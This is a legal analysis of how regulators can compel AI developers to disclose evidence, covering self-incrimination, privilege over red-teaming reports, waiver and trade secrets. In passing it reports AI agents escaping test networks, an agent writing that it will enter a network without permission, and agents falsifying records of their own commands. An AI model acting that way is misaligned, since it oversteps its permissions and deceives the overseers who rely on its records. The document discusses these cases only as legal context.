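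EU law gives companies a small part of the privilege against self-incrimination, which comes from competition cases where companies challenged the Commission's requests for information. The Court of Justice decided two such cases on the same grounds in October 1989, one brought by the chemical company Orkem and the other by the chemical company Solvay. In Solvay's case, the European Court of Justice (1989) found that a company has no general right to refuse to give evidence against itself, but that the Commission cannot force it to give answers that might amount to admitting an infringement, which the Commission has to prove.

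Orkem had to hand over documents and state facts. But the Commission had also asked it to describe "every step or concerted measure" that companies had considered or taken to support price increases. In *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the Court saw this as an attempt to make Orkem admit to price-fixing. Describing any such step would have meant admitting that the companies had acted together.

In the Court of First Instance case *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Commission suspected that European and Japanese makers of steel tubes had met to fix prices. It asked Mannesmann, a German producer, for the date and place of each meeting, the names of those who attended, and any minutes and internal notes. If Mannesmann could not find the documents for a meeting, it had to describe the meeting's purpose and what the participants had decided.

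The court ruled that the Commission could not demand those descriptions, because providing them might force Mannesmann to admit that it had joined an unlawful agreement. But it refused to recognise an absolute right to silence, which it thought would interfere too much with enforcing the law. A company that hands over damaging documents can still argue later that the Commission has misread them. The Commission itself accepted that it could not question companies about the intention or purpose of their conduct.

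Later cases show how much work a company may have to do to supply facts. The Commission suspected Qualcomm, a US chip designer, of selling some chipsets below cost to drive out a competitor. In 2017 it demanded further data on prices and costs, with a penalty of €580,000 for each day of delay. Qualcomm objected that it did not store the data in the requested format and that it would have to help build the case against itself. The European Court of Justice's *Qualcomm, Inc. and Qualcomm Europe, Inc. v European Commission* (2021) summarises the General Court's reasons for rejecting these objections: the information was purely factual, only Qualcomm had it, and organising it into a new document did not make it a confession. The Court of Justice dismissed Qualcomm's appeal.

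Articles 91, 92 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention the right against self-incrimination. The EU's main competition regulation does, in a recital (part of the introduction that explains a law's purpose), under which companies need not admit an infringement but must still answer factual questions. The AI Act's omission probably makes little difference, because the regulation in force when the Court decided *Orkem* did not mention the right either, and the Court derived it from the general right of defence. The Commission must respect that right when it uses the AI Act, and an implementing regulation such as 2026/1755, which governs access to models, could not take it away.

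### Human-rights cases and other countries

The European Convention on Human Rights binds all EU member states and the United Kingdom. It does not mention self-incrimination, but the European Court of Human Rights has read a privilege against it into the right to a fair trial. In *Funke v. France* (1993), French customs officers believed that Jean-Gustave Funke had foreign bank accounts and had him fined for refusing to hand over the statements. The court held that France had violated his right to stay silent because the officers were trying to make him supply evidence that they could not or would not get elsewhere.

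*Funke* seemed to protect existing documents, but *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996) suggested otherwise. British inspectors had made Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, answer questions about a takeover or risk punishment for contempt. Prosecutors then read his answers to a jury. The court found a violation, even though some of the answers were not directly incriminating. It added that the privilege does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant, or breath and blood samples.

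In *De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022), the court made its decisions in *Funke* and *Saunders* easier to reconcile. An authority can generally compel someone to produce specific documents that it knows exist, but it cannot go on what the court called a "fishing expedition". A developer could try to use this limit against a request for every document about every evaluation. However, all three applicants were individuals, and the court does not appear to have decided how far the privilege protects a large company.

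Other common-law countries disagree about companies:

- In England, companies have had the privilege since at least 1939, but Parliament has removed it from many investigations. It often lets investigators compel answers and then limits how prosecutors can use them.
- In Australia, the High Court ruled by four to three in *Environment Protection Authority v. Caltex* (1993) that companies have no privilege. The oil company had to produce records of the waste that its refinery discharged into the sea.
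- In Canada, the Supreme Court held in *R. v. Amway* (1989) that a company cannot be a "witness", so the government can question one of its officers even when the company is the accused. Individuals usually have to answer too, but prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against them.

A British law giving the AI Security Institute power to demand evaluations would therefore need to specify whether developers could claim the privilege against self-incrimination, whereas an Australian law could omit this.

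### Five kinds of AI evidence

Most of these rules date from a time when the evidence was paper or testimony. The table applies them to five things an authority might want from an AI developer. The answers for the EU assume the request is otherwise lawful.

| Evidence | Can a US company refuse? | Can a provider refuse the European Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing red-team report | No | No |
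| Written answer on why it released a flawed model | No | It must give facts, but probably not its motives |
| New evaluation that the authority orders | Not on this ground | Probably not on this ground; undecided |
| A model's own written reasoning | No | No for existing logs; undecided for new explanations |
| Access for a regulator to run the model | Not on this ground | Probably not on this ground; undecided |

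A red-team report is the easiest case for compelled disclosure, because the developer wrote it before anyone asked for it. If the report states that the model helped testers plan an attack, the company has to hand over that statement with the rest. A provider might object that the AI Act forced it to write the report, but this should not help much, because the Act imposes the duty on all providers of the most capable models, not just those under investigation. A report prepared under a lawyer's direction raises a separate question of legal privilege.

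A US company has to answer if an authority asks why it released a model after its own tests had found a dangerous flaw. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court said that a company must appoint someone who can reply without incriminating himself. The Court also allowed prosecutors to use answers from a civil case in a criminal one, but warned that the government should not bring a civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution. Any company that faces both kinds of investigation, as OpenAI does in Florida, therefore risks having its civil answers used in a criminal case.

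In the EU, whether a provider can refuse to answer the Commission's question depends on how it is worded. The Commission can require facts, such as which test results the release committee saw and on what date it approved the model. The provider can refuse to answer "Why did you release the model when you knew it posed a systemic risk?", because answering would mean admitting most of a breach. The Commission may not be able to compel an answer even to a neutral "why" question, because it can fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, and the company's reasons are evidence of that. Mannesmann's case gives the provider a good basis for refusing.

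The Commission can often avoid this problem by asking for documents. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to record, before releasing a model, why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. The Commission can ask for that record and for the messages in which staff discussed the decision. The right to withhold admissions therefore protects a company less if it writes down its reasons, as the code requires, than if it decides in unrecorded meetings.

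An order to run a new evaluation raises a harder question than an order to hand over existing records, because the evidence doesn't exist until the developer creates it. A US company would have to argue that the authority lacks the legal power to order tests, since companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. In the EU, the Commission could compare the test to a breath sample, because the developer has to run the test but doesn't choose how the model behaves, just as a driver has to blow into the device but doesn't choose the reading.

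The comparison is only partly convincing, because the provider affects the result by choosing how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how hard testers try to get past its safeguards. If the Commission specified all of this, the result would be close to a measurement. But if it ordered the provider to "demonstrate how the model could cause serious harm", the provider would be using its own expertise to prove the case against it. No court appears to have decided at what point such an order would breach the right against self-incrimination. The Commission can avoid the dispute by using Article 92 to do the testing itself.

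Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can look like a confession. An agent might write that it knows it lacks permission to enter a network and will do so anyway. The company still has to produce the log because it is a company record. The model has no privilege of its own, since, as Kennedy wrote in *Braswell*, the right belongs to "a natural person" and protects human thought. The text also does not show what the company thought or intended, so prosecutors would need evidence that staff had read it or should have.

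An authority might also order the developer to ask the model why it attacked. The model's answer would be new text, created only because of the order. A European provider could argue that this is a compelled answer, and the Commission could respond that the words come from the model and not from the company. The reliability argument favours the provider, because models can give plausible but false explanations of their behaviour, and some agents in the July transcripts had falsified records of their own commands. But unreliability is mainly a reason to give the answer little weight. No court appears to have ruled on this question either.

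When a regulator runs the model itself, the company is giving it something to inspect. US judges often contrast the key to a strongbox, which a suspect can be made to surrender, with the combination to a safe, which is in the suspect's mind. Access to a model on the company's servers is mostly like the key. Engineers may still need to explain how to set the model up, but those explanations are factual, and *Qualcomm* suggests that a company must supply facts even when compiling them takes some effort. An individual developer whose only copy of the weights is encrypted would have a better argument for refusing, because US courts disagree about whether a suspect must reveal a password.

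### Testimony by executives and engineers

On 26 October the FTC sent demands for testimony to executives at Anthropic. It had also sent them to individuals at other AI companies, but its spokesperson would not give details, according to *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Although the demands are part of a civil investigation, the witnesses keep their privilege against self-incrimination, so they can refuse to answer any question if the answer might help to convict them of a crime later.

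Witnesses can refuse to answer only if they face a real danger of prosecution, which depends on what they did. US laws against hacking generally apply to people who break into computers deliberately, so an engineer whose AI agents escaped against her wishes may have little to fear from them. An executive who approved safety claims he knew to be false while the company was selling shares would have much more to fear. Witnesses normally have to attend and object to each question in turn, and cannot simply send a letter declining to take part.

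A judge or jury in a civil case may treat a person's refusal to answer as evidence against them, although a jury in a criminal trial may not. A chief executive who refuses to discuss the company's safety tests may also alarm investors and customers. The FTC can compel a witness to answer by granting immunity, if the Justice Department approves. Prosecutors then cannot use the answers, or any evidence the answers lead to, against that witness. The Justice Department may be reluctant to approve immunity if it is considering charging the witness.

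Florida law gives this kind of protection more readily. People whom prosecutors subpoena generally have to testify even if their answers incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot then use the testimony against them. Uthmeier's office therefore has a good reason to demand OpenAI's documents and staff lists before it questions anyone. Compelling an employee to testify too early might make that person much harder to prosecute.

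A subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) demands written "responses" as well as documents, and defines OpenAI to include all of its employees and officers. The company must answer, but the definition cannot take away an employee's own privilege against self-incrimination. An engineer who fears prosecution can decline to draft an answer about what she did, and OpenAI must then find someone else to answer for the company.

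### Documents in the hands of staff and former staff

Individuals have less protection for documents than for testimony, but producing documents can itself count as testimony. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), a prosecutor ordered Webster Hubbell, a former Justice Department official, to produce eleven broad categories of papers. Hubbell received immunity for producing them, delivered 13,120 pages and then faced tax charges based on what they contained. The Supreme Court held that the charges had to be dismissed. Hubbell had needed to use "the contents of his own mind" to identify and sort the papers, so the government had in effect made him testify and then used his testimony against him.

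An engineer could rely on *Hubbell* if investigators asked her to search her private notebooks for everything about dangerous tests, but not if they already knew about a particular notebook and could show that she had it. Lawyers would then call the notebook's existence and location a "foregone conclusion", because the investigators learn nothing new about either when she hands it over.

*Hubbell* protects only papers that a person holds for herself. If the engineer keeps a training run's logs for her employer, *Braswell* applies, and she must produce them even if they show that she ignored a warning. But in *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a union official's punishment for refusing to say where the union's books were, even though he had not produced them. An engineer can similarly refuse to explain what happened to missing logs if the answer might show that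 she deleted them. An engineer in that position should not be the one who swears to Alabama that OpenAI's response is complete.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether former employees who still have company documents can use the privilege against self-incrimination to avoid handing them over. Raush counts five courts that have considered the question in *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine*. The Second, Third and Ninth Circuits allow former employees to claim the privilege because they are no longer the company's agents. The Eleventh and D.C. Circuits do not, because the documents still belong to the company, although the D.C. case concerned former government officials, not company staff.

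The Eleventh Circuit's case involved a bank employee who had taken copies of records to defend himself against a possible prosecution. The court feared that if he could refuse to produce them, leaving a company would become an easy way to hide evidence. The Second Circuit's case involved three officers who had resigned after a grand jury subpoenaed their company. Two of them had helped produce documents while still employed, but the court let all three refuse once they had left. It also noted that its similar earlier ruling had not seriously hindered investigations.

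Raush sides with the Second Circuit, and his reading of *Braswell* is persuasive. The majority there relied on the idea that an employee produces documents on the company's behalf, which a former employee can't do. Raush suggests that investigators could instead use search warrants or prosecute people who steal company documents, but the FTC has no power to do either.

For AI developers, the disagreement matters mainly for private notes and for the only surviving copies of files that the company deleted. Test logs and training records usually remain on the company's servers when an employee leaves, and the company must produce them whoever else has a copy. Whistleblowers could need the privilege as much as executives do. For example, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. If any of them had kept company files, handing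 over those files might help to prove that the employee took them unlawfully. A federal court in California would probably let the employee refuse, but one in Alabama probably would not.

### Individuals under EU law

The EU also protects individuals better than companies. In *DB v. Consob* (2021), the Italian financial regulator, Consob, had fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing and €50,000 for refusing to answer its questions. The Court of Justice held that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to silence when their answers could lead to a criminal conviction or a penalty severe enough to count as criminal. The right covers facts as well as admissions, and the Court refused to apply *Orkem* to individuals. But people can't use the right to skip a hearing or delay the proceedings.

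An employee's right not to incriminate himself will rarely affect requests under the AI Act, because Article 91 lets the Commission question only providers. The law is less clear when the person who must reply for the company would incriminate himself by doing so, for example if a national prosecutor is also investigating. The company could probably ask someone else to answer, as in the United States, but a small start-up may have nobody else who knows the facts.

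The Act also allows an individual to be a provider. Someone who develops a general-purpose model alone and releases it in Europe could receive a request under Article 91 and be fined up to €15 million for refusing it. A fine of that size might well count as criminal, and the developer could then argue that *DB v. Consob* lets him withhold even the facts that OpenAI would have to supply. His argument would be weaker for documents that already existed, given *Saunders* and *De Legé*. No court appears to have decided whether the AI Act's fines are severe enough for this right to apply.

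## Evaluations carried out under a lawyer's direction

A company cannot withhold a red-team report just because the report incriminates it, but it may be able to withhold one that it commissioned to get legal advice. Some lawyers therefore suggest that developers run part of their red-teaming through counsel. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that good testing leaves a long paper trail, which an opponent in court could use to show that the developer knew about a flaw and did too little to fix it.

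This protection suits tests for copyright infringement or discrimination better than tests of whether a model can hack or escape. It also works best when few people read the results, which makes problems harder to fix if the engineers who would fix them are left out.

### Privilege and work product in the United States

Attorney-client privilege requires a communication between a client and a lawyer that they intend to keep confidential, do keep confidential, and make to obtain or provide legal advice, as Stein (2026) set out in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

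Attorney-client privilege can cover what junior employees tell their company's lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug maker's lawyers had sent managers around the world a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to the senior managers who decide how the company acts on legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because lower-level employees may have the information a lawyer needs. An engineer can therefore answer a company lawyer's questions about a failed safety test in confidence.

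But *Upjohn* protects only the communication. The tax authorities could still question the same employees about the payments. Similarly, Eichen and colleagues warn that an opponent can ask staff what a model can do, even if they learned it only from a privileged report. An existing test log also doesn't become privileged when somebody emails it to a lawyer.

OpenAI's copyright litigation shows how privilege applies to training records. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, and OpenAI used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted the two datasets in mid-2022 and later refused to discuss its reasons because lawyers had been involved. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce most of the disputed Slack messages and emails, including some about training, because they were not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI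 Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In November she ruled that OpenAI had also lost its privilege over the lawyers' communications about the deletion. Judge Stein reversed that ruling in February 2026, which let OpenAI withhold those communications. OpenAI had already recovered versions of the datasets and handed them over, and Stein said its counsel had improperly told a witness not to answer a question about unprivileged facts.

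Lawyers usually need technical help to red-team a model. *United States v. Kovel* (1961) extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's finances, much as an interpreter would. The privilege does not apply if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. A developer would have to show that its testers were helping a lawyer give legal advice, rather than simply telling the company how to make the model safer.

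Many tests serve both legal advice and other purposes. Most courts then ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose, but they disagree about how strictly to apply that test. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a military contractor had investigated alleged fraud by its staff. The trial judge held that the investigation was not privileged because federal rules required contractors to look into such allegations anyway. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that legal advice need only be "one of the significant purposes". That standard would help a developer whose tests are also required by law. The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether to adopt it, and in 2023 the Supreme Court heard a case on the question but dismissed it without deciding.

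Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because they expect litigation. It does not apply if the company would have produced a substantially similar document anyway. It is also weaker than attorney-client privilege, because an opponent who badly needs the material and cannot get an equivalent elsewhere can obtain the facts in it, though seldom the lawyers' opinions.

### What happened to data-breach reports

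When Eichen and colleagues wrote, while President Biden's executive order was still in force, no court had ruled on whether these protections cover AI red-teaming, and none appears to have done so since. The law firm Crowell & Moring has been tracking rulings on privilege and AI, several of which concern people who used chatbots to work on their own cases. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a criminal defendant could not withhold his exchanges with an AI platform. According to White & Case's *Navigating legal professional privilege under EU law in the age of AI*, sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The same reasoning would defeat a privilege claim by a developer that ran a test on its own initiative and then forwarded the results to counsel.

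Data breach reports are a closer comparison, because they too are technical documents about a security failure, and both engineers and lawyers want to read them.

Capital One, a US bank, discovered in July 2019 that an intruder had taken the data of about 106 million people. It hired a law firm the next day, and four days later the firm hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this work. The new agreement kept the services and payment terms and changed only who directed Mandiant and received its report. The bank first paid from a budget for "business critical" expenses and later reclassified the cost as legal. The law firm received the report, which then went to the bank's legal department, its board, its auditor, financial regulators and about 50 employees outside the legal department, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's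 *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

Customers suing Capital One asked for the report and won. The magistrate judge accepted that litigation was likely when Mandiant wrote it, but found that the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the lawsuits. The district judge agreed in June 2020, and treated the report's wide circulation as evidence of its purpose. Capital One complained that the ruling would push companies towards unfamiliar investigators, or discourage them from arranging help before a breach. The judge replied that the bank could have used a different vendor, a different scope of work or a separate team.

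After hackers stole a client's information in 2017, the law firm Clark Hill said that its usual security vendor, eSentire, had dealt with the attack for business purposes while a consultancy, Duff & Phelps, investigated separately for the firm's outside lawyers. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (Boasberg, 2021), the judge found little evidence of two investigations. eSentire had produced no findings, and evidence of its work stopped just as Duff & Phelps arrived. The firm had also said in its sworn answers that everything it knew about the attack's progression came from its outside lawyers and their consultants.

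The work-product claim failed because any law firm would have needed to find out how the hackers got in. The attorney-client claim also failed. The report contained pages of recommendations for tightening security, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg concluded that the firm wanted the consultants' expertise in cybersecurity, not its lawyers' advice.

Other companies have managed to withhold such reports. The retailer Target withheld most of its lawyers' work on a 2013 breach largely because it had run a genuine second investigation for business purposes and disclosed the results. Experian, a credit bureau, withheld a report that it had not shown in full to its own incident-response team. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit protected law firms' investigations for FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, after a bribery scandal, although the company had also used the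 findings for business decisions. But FirstEnergy's lawyers were investigating possible crimes, which is more obviously legal work than finding a security flaw in a network.

By this reasoning, a test of whether a hiring model discriminates by race has a fair chance of protection, because the lawyer has to apply discrimination law to the results. A test of whether an agent can break out of its network has a poor chance, because the question is technical and any careful developer would want the answer. A developer could reply that SB 53 and the EU AI Act have made such tests a matter of legal compliance, which might persuade a court that follows *Kellogg Brown & Root*. But the same argument would weaken a work-product claim, because a company legally required to run a test would run it whether or not it expected to be sued.

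### Lawyers' advice and the European Commission

EU law has its own legal professional privilege, which the courts developed in competition cases. *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982) protected confidential communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). At first the privilege covered only communications about the client's defence, but White & Case explain that a 2022 judgment extended it to legal advice in general. The privilege also covers documents a company prepares exclusively to get advice from such a lawyer.

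A developer in San Francisco could easily fall outside this rule. Lawyers at its usual American law firm do not count unless they are also qualified in Europe. The word "exclusively" is stricter than any American test of purpose. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to carry out and document adversarial testing, so they could hardly say that they did it only to consult a lawyer.

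The rule does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (C-550/07 P), officials had copied two emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. The Court of Justice held in 2010 that the emails were not privileged. It reasoned that an employed lawyer cannot "ignore the commercial strategies pursued by his employer" (quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2025). Bird & Bird's *EU* points out that even sound advice can become evidence against a company that did not follow it. If an in-house lawyer at an AI developer warned in writing that the pre-release tests were inadequate, the Commission could use the warning to argue that the company had acted intentionally or negligently.

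Nobody has confirmed that *Akzo* applies to the AI Act. The European Commission's implementing regulation on AI Act proceedings protects business secrets but contains no rule on legal privilege. Providers still have some privilege, because the Court has based it partly on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission whichever law it is enforcing. In *EU Legal Professional Privilege and In-house Lawyers*, Mason Hayes & Curran expects the Commission to apply the privilege rules it uses in competition cases, which exclude in-house lawyers, and the dispute to reach the courts.

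The Commission's competition staff defended the exclusion in a November 2025 policy brief, which Freshfields' *Between Akzo and the Charter* describes as not yet an official position. They argued that only five member states protect in-house advice in domestic competition investigations, that nobody had shown that wider protection improves compliance, and that companies could abuse it to hide wrongdoing. Goodwin (2025) objects that the present rule favours companies rich enough to send every sensitive question to an outside firm. Van Bael & Bellis (2025) argue that the brief gives too little weight to the 2022 judgment, which rested on the right to private life and covered advice as well as defence.

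Goodwin's objection is a fair criticism of the policy, and it applies to small AI developers too. But the reasoning in *Akzo* depends on the lawyer being an employee, not on competition law, so the Court is unlikely to treat an AI company's lawyers differently. The rule may come under review. In August 2026 the ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, applied to join a General Court case over a bid to make in-house counsel disclose documents (So, 2026, *ACC applies to intervene in European General Court*).

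### Showing a report to one authority

A company can waive privilege over a document by showing it to outsiders. Developers under investigation often want to cooperate and may offer a reassuring test report. In the United States, a developer that voluntarily gives a privileged report to the FTC will usually have to give it to Alabama and to private plaintiffs as well.

Companies have asked courts to recognise "selective waiver", which would let them share a privileged document with a regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit accepted the idea in 1978, but most federal appeals courts that have considered it since have refused. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer had waived privilege by giving documents to federal prosecutors, even though they had promised not to pass them to private parties except where the law required it.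 The lawyer had received a subpoena, but the court treated the disclosure as voluntary because he had not objected to it.

A developer that receives a subpoena should claim privilege before it hands anything over. US courts generally do not treat privilege as waived when a company objects and then complies with a court order. This matters for in-house legal advice, which the European Commission can probably demand even though it is privileged in America. If the company protests and produces the advice only under threat of a fine, it has a good argument that American plaintiffs cannot obtain it.

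Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because only disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, waives it. A friendly outside evaluator may not be an adversary, but an agency investigating the company usually is. The Second Circuit has suggested that a confidentiality agreement with the agency might preserve the protection. In Clark Hill's case, the plaintiff argued that giving the report to the FBI was a waiver, but Judge Boasberg did not need to decide the question.

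If a company publishes only the favourable parts of a privileged report, a court may order it to produce the rest. According to Eichen and colleagues, judges consider whether the company was seeking an advantage, whether it held back the unfavourable parts and how much detail it disclosed. They conclude that companies are safest telling regulators and the public little or nothing about privileged red-teaming. That is sensible advice for litigation, but it is hard to reconcile with laws that require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

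Stating a fact is less likely to waive privilege than releasing part of a report. OpenAI had told the authors that it deleted the book datasets "due to non-use", and Wang held that this waived its privilege over the lawyers' advice. Stein disagreed because the phrase revealed nothing a lawyer had said. He also held that OpenAI could deny infringing copyright wilfully without waiving anything, whereas a company that claims it honestly believed its conduct was legal puts its lawyers' advice in issue. A developer accused of deceptive safety claims would face the same choice. If its defence is that its lawyers reviewed the tests and approved the claims, it will probably have to disclose what they wrote.

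### The crime-fraud exception

Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection both fail if the client used the lawyer to commit or hide a crime or fraud. Under the test Stein applied, the opponent must show probable cause to believe that the communication itself furthered the crime or fraud and that somebody intended it to help carry out or conceal the wrongdoing. Judges can read the disputed documents in private before deciding, and Wang read a sample of OpenAI's.

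Whether the exception applies depends partly on when the advice was given. The authors suing OpenAI argued that it covered the company's legal communications about deleting the pirated books. Wang rejected this, partly because the alleged crime was the downloading, which had happened years before the advice. Stein considered her conclusion well founded.

The crime-fraud exception does not apply when a developer asks its lawyers whether a past intrusion broke the law, even if they conclude that it did. It could well apply if the lawyers help staff destroy test logs covered by a subpoena, or help write safety claims that everyone involved knows are false. A judge in Washington, D.C., has applied it to legal advice that Meta's researchers received. Merely sending a test through counsel in the hope of keeping it confidential is not fraud, but if the lawyers added nothing, the developer would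 lose its claim to confidentiality for the same reason Capital One did.

### The same test before release and after an incident

Suppose a developer's safety team tests every model before release to see whether an agent can get out of its test network. The test has 200 tasks, each run ten times. In March, the agent escapes in 14 of the 2,000 runs. The report goes to the managers who approve releases and to 60 engineers.

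In September a customer's copy of the agent breaks into another company's servers. The developer's outside law firm expects lawsuits and, to advise on liability, hires a separate testing company to repeat the 2,000 runs. In the repeat runs, the agent escapes 16 times. The table shows the likely legal position if an authority then demands everything.

| Material | March test | September test, US authority | September test, European Commission |
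|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Developer must produce it | Developer can probably withhold it | Developer can withhold it only if a European-qualified outside lawyer needed it and it had no other purpose |
| Transcripts of the runs | Developer must produce them | Disputed: probably work product, but an authority with a strong need may get the facts in them | Unsettled |
| Number of escapes | Developer must state it | Developer must state it if it knows | Developer must state it if it knows |
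| Law firm's advice on liability | None exists | Developer can withhold it | Developer can withhold it if the lawyer is European-qualified |

The developer has a good claim to withhold the September report in the United States, because it would not have commissioned the report without the threat of lawsuits and already had an ordinary test of its own. The claim would be much weaker if the developer had skipped its own investigation and used the law firm's report to find and repair the flaw, as Clark Hill did. Even if the claim succeeded, a list of withheld documents like the one Alabama requires would reveal that the report exists, and investigators could then ask what the company knows about the model's escapes.

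An authority's need for the September transcripts depends partly on what other evidence it can get. The FTC cannot make a developer give it working access to a model, so it might argue that it has no other way to see how the agent behaved. The developer would reply that the FTC already has 2,000 similar transcripts from March. The European Commission can run the test itself under Article 92, so it may not think the report is worth a dispute over privilege.

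Engineers lose most from the September arrangement. In March all 60 could read the report, question the testers and try a repair. In September the lawyers would want to restrict the findings to the few people who need them for the legal work, perhaps five. Suppose that nine of the 16 escapes used a flaw that the March test had missed. The engineers who maintain the network would need to know about it at once, as would the on-call staff who decide whether an alarm is serious. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff advised that a suspicious run need not stop.

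The law firm could send the engineers a short instruction to fix the flaw. But they would then fix only that flaw, without seeing the transcripts that might lead them to others, and an authority could demand the instruction because it would be an ordinary business record. Or the safety team could repeat the test separately, as Target did with its breach investigation. That would take another 2,000 runs, and the flaw would remain until the team found it. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), which promotes the firm's own testing service, says that red-teaming works best when testers and developers repeat it together. They can't do this if the testers aren't free to talk to the engineers.

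A developer can avoid most of this by putting the technical findings in an ordinary report that every relevant engineer can read, and keeping only the lawyers' analysis of liability confidential. An authority could then demand the technical report, but for tests of hacking or escape this is a small disadvantage, because the developer would probably have struggled to withhold the findings anyway.

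## Trade secrets as a ground for refusal or compensation

A technical report that a developer can't withhold as privileged may still contain methods that its competitors would like to copy. Secrecy alone rarely lets the developer refuse a regulator, because an official can read a trade secret without making it public. The developer has a stronger objection to a law that makes it publish its methods, because publication destroys the trade secret, and in the United States it may be able to claim compensation.

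### Which AI records are trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects business, scientific and technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if the information has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive similarly covers information that specialists in the field don't generally know and can't easily access, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect.

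Leading developers can usually show that they protect their records. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, lists confidentiality agreements, storage locations known only to approved staff, and access that expires when a project ends in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It is harder to show that a record is valuable because it is secret, and not merely that its disclosure would embarrass the developer.

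The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. A company may lose sales if disclosure reveals its product's harmful side effects. But the Court noted that this loss comes from customers valuing the product less, not from competitors catching up, so the company has not lost a trade secret. The table applies the same test to AI records.

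| Record | What a competitor could do with it | Claim to be a trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| List of datasets | Obtain sources it had missed | Good for unusual sources, weak for well-known public ones |
| Data mixture (the share of each kind of data) | Copy the proportions without repeating the experiments | Strong |
| Training settings | Train a similar model more cheaply | Strong, unless the developer has published them |
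| Model weights | Run or modify the model itself | Very strong, unless the developer has released them |
| Evaluation prompts | Train its own model to pass the test | Fairly strong if unpublished |
| Test results | Usually very little | Weak, unless they show how to improve a model |

Dataset lists are the most disputed item. Many developers use the same large collections of web pages, so a competitor learns nothing new when a developer names one. Naming a less obvious source can help a competitor. xAI gives the example of a developer that assembles legal briefs to train a model for lawyers, an idea a competitor could copy as soon as it heard of it. But a developer may also hide a source because using it was legally risky, as with the pirated books on which OpenAI trained early models. In that case, secrecy mainly protects the developer from lawsuits.

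Data mixtures are valuable because they are expensive to find. Suppose a developer spends $10 million testing 40 mixtures of web pages, books, code and mathematics on small models, at $250,000 a run, before training its main model. A competitor that sees the percentages in the best mixture can save most of that money. Run logs can be valuable for the same reason, since they also record which settings failed.

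Evaluation prompts are an unusual case because a competitor that trains on them improves its model's score without making the model safer. Disclosure therefore harms the developer mainly by making the test less useful, rather than by reducing its lead over competitors. Prompts about biological weapons might also help a criminal, which is a good reason not to publish them but is unrelated to trade secrets.

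A developer whose agents often escape from their test network would prefer to keep the escape rate secret, but a competitor can't build anything with that number. The EU directive makes the developer's argument slightly stronger, because its introduction treats harm to a company's business or financial interests as a sign of commercial value. However, the information must still be valuable because it is secret, and the directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. If a report compares escape rates under three training methods, the developer has good grounds for redacting the methods but weak grounds for redacting the rates.

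### Why secrecy rarely defeats a regulator

US courts protect trade secrets less strictly than privileged legal advice. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), a law student wanted the committee that sets US monetary policy to release its instructions for trading government securities as soon as it adopted them. The Supreme Court observed that there is "no absolute privilege for trade secrets" and that judges rarely forbid disclosure altogether, but more often limit who may see the material. Unusually, the government was the party seeking secrecy, but courts take the same approach to companies.

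A company that objects in court generally has to show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosing it would cause harm. The other side then has to show that it needs the information. A competitor suing the company may struggle to do this, because its own engineers could use what they learn. An agency has an easier case, since it doesn't sell AI models. The information remains a trade secret if the agency keeps it confidential, just as it does when an employee reads it under a confidentiality agreement.

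The EU directive leads to the same result because it leaves in place EU and national rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest. A provider therefore can't use the directive to refuse a request for its data mixture under Article 91 of the AI Act, or to avoid publishing the training-data summary that the Act requires. It would have to argue instead that these demands violate its rights to property and to run a business under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows proportionate limits on both.

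Developers would usually do better to negotiate over who will read the material and how the authority will store it. These terms matter most for model weights, because a thief needs only one copy. A developer could reasonably offer to let officials inspect the weights on its own servers, but this concerns how it complies and is not a ground for refusing.

### When publication requires compensation

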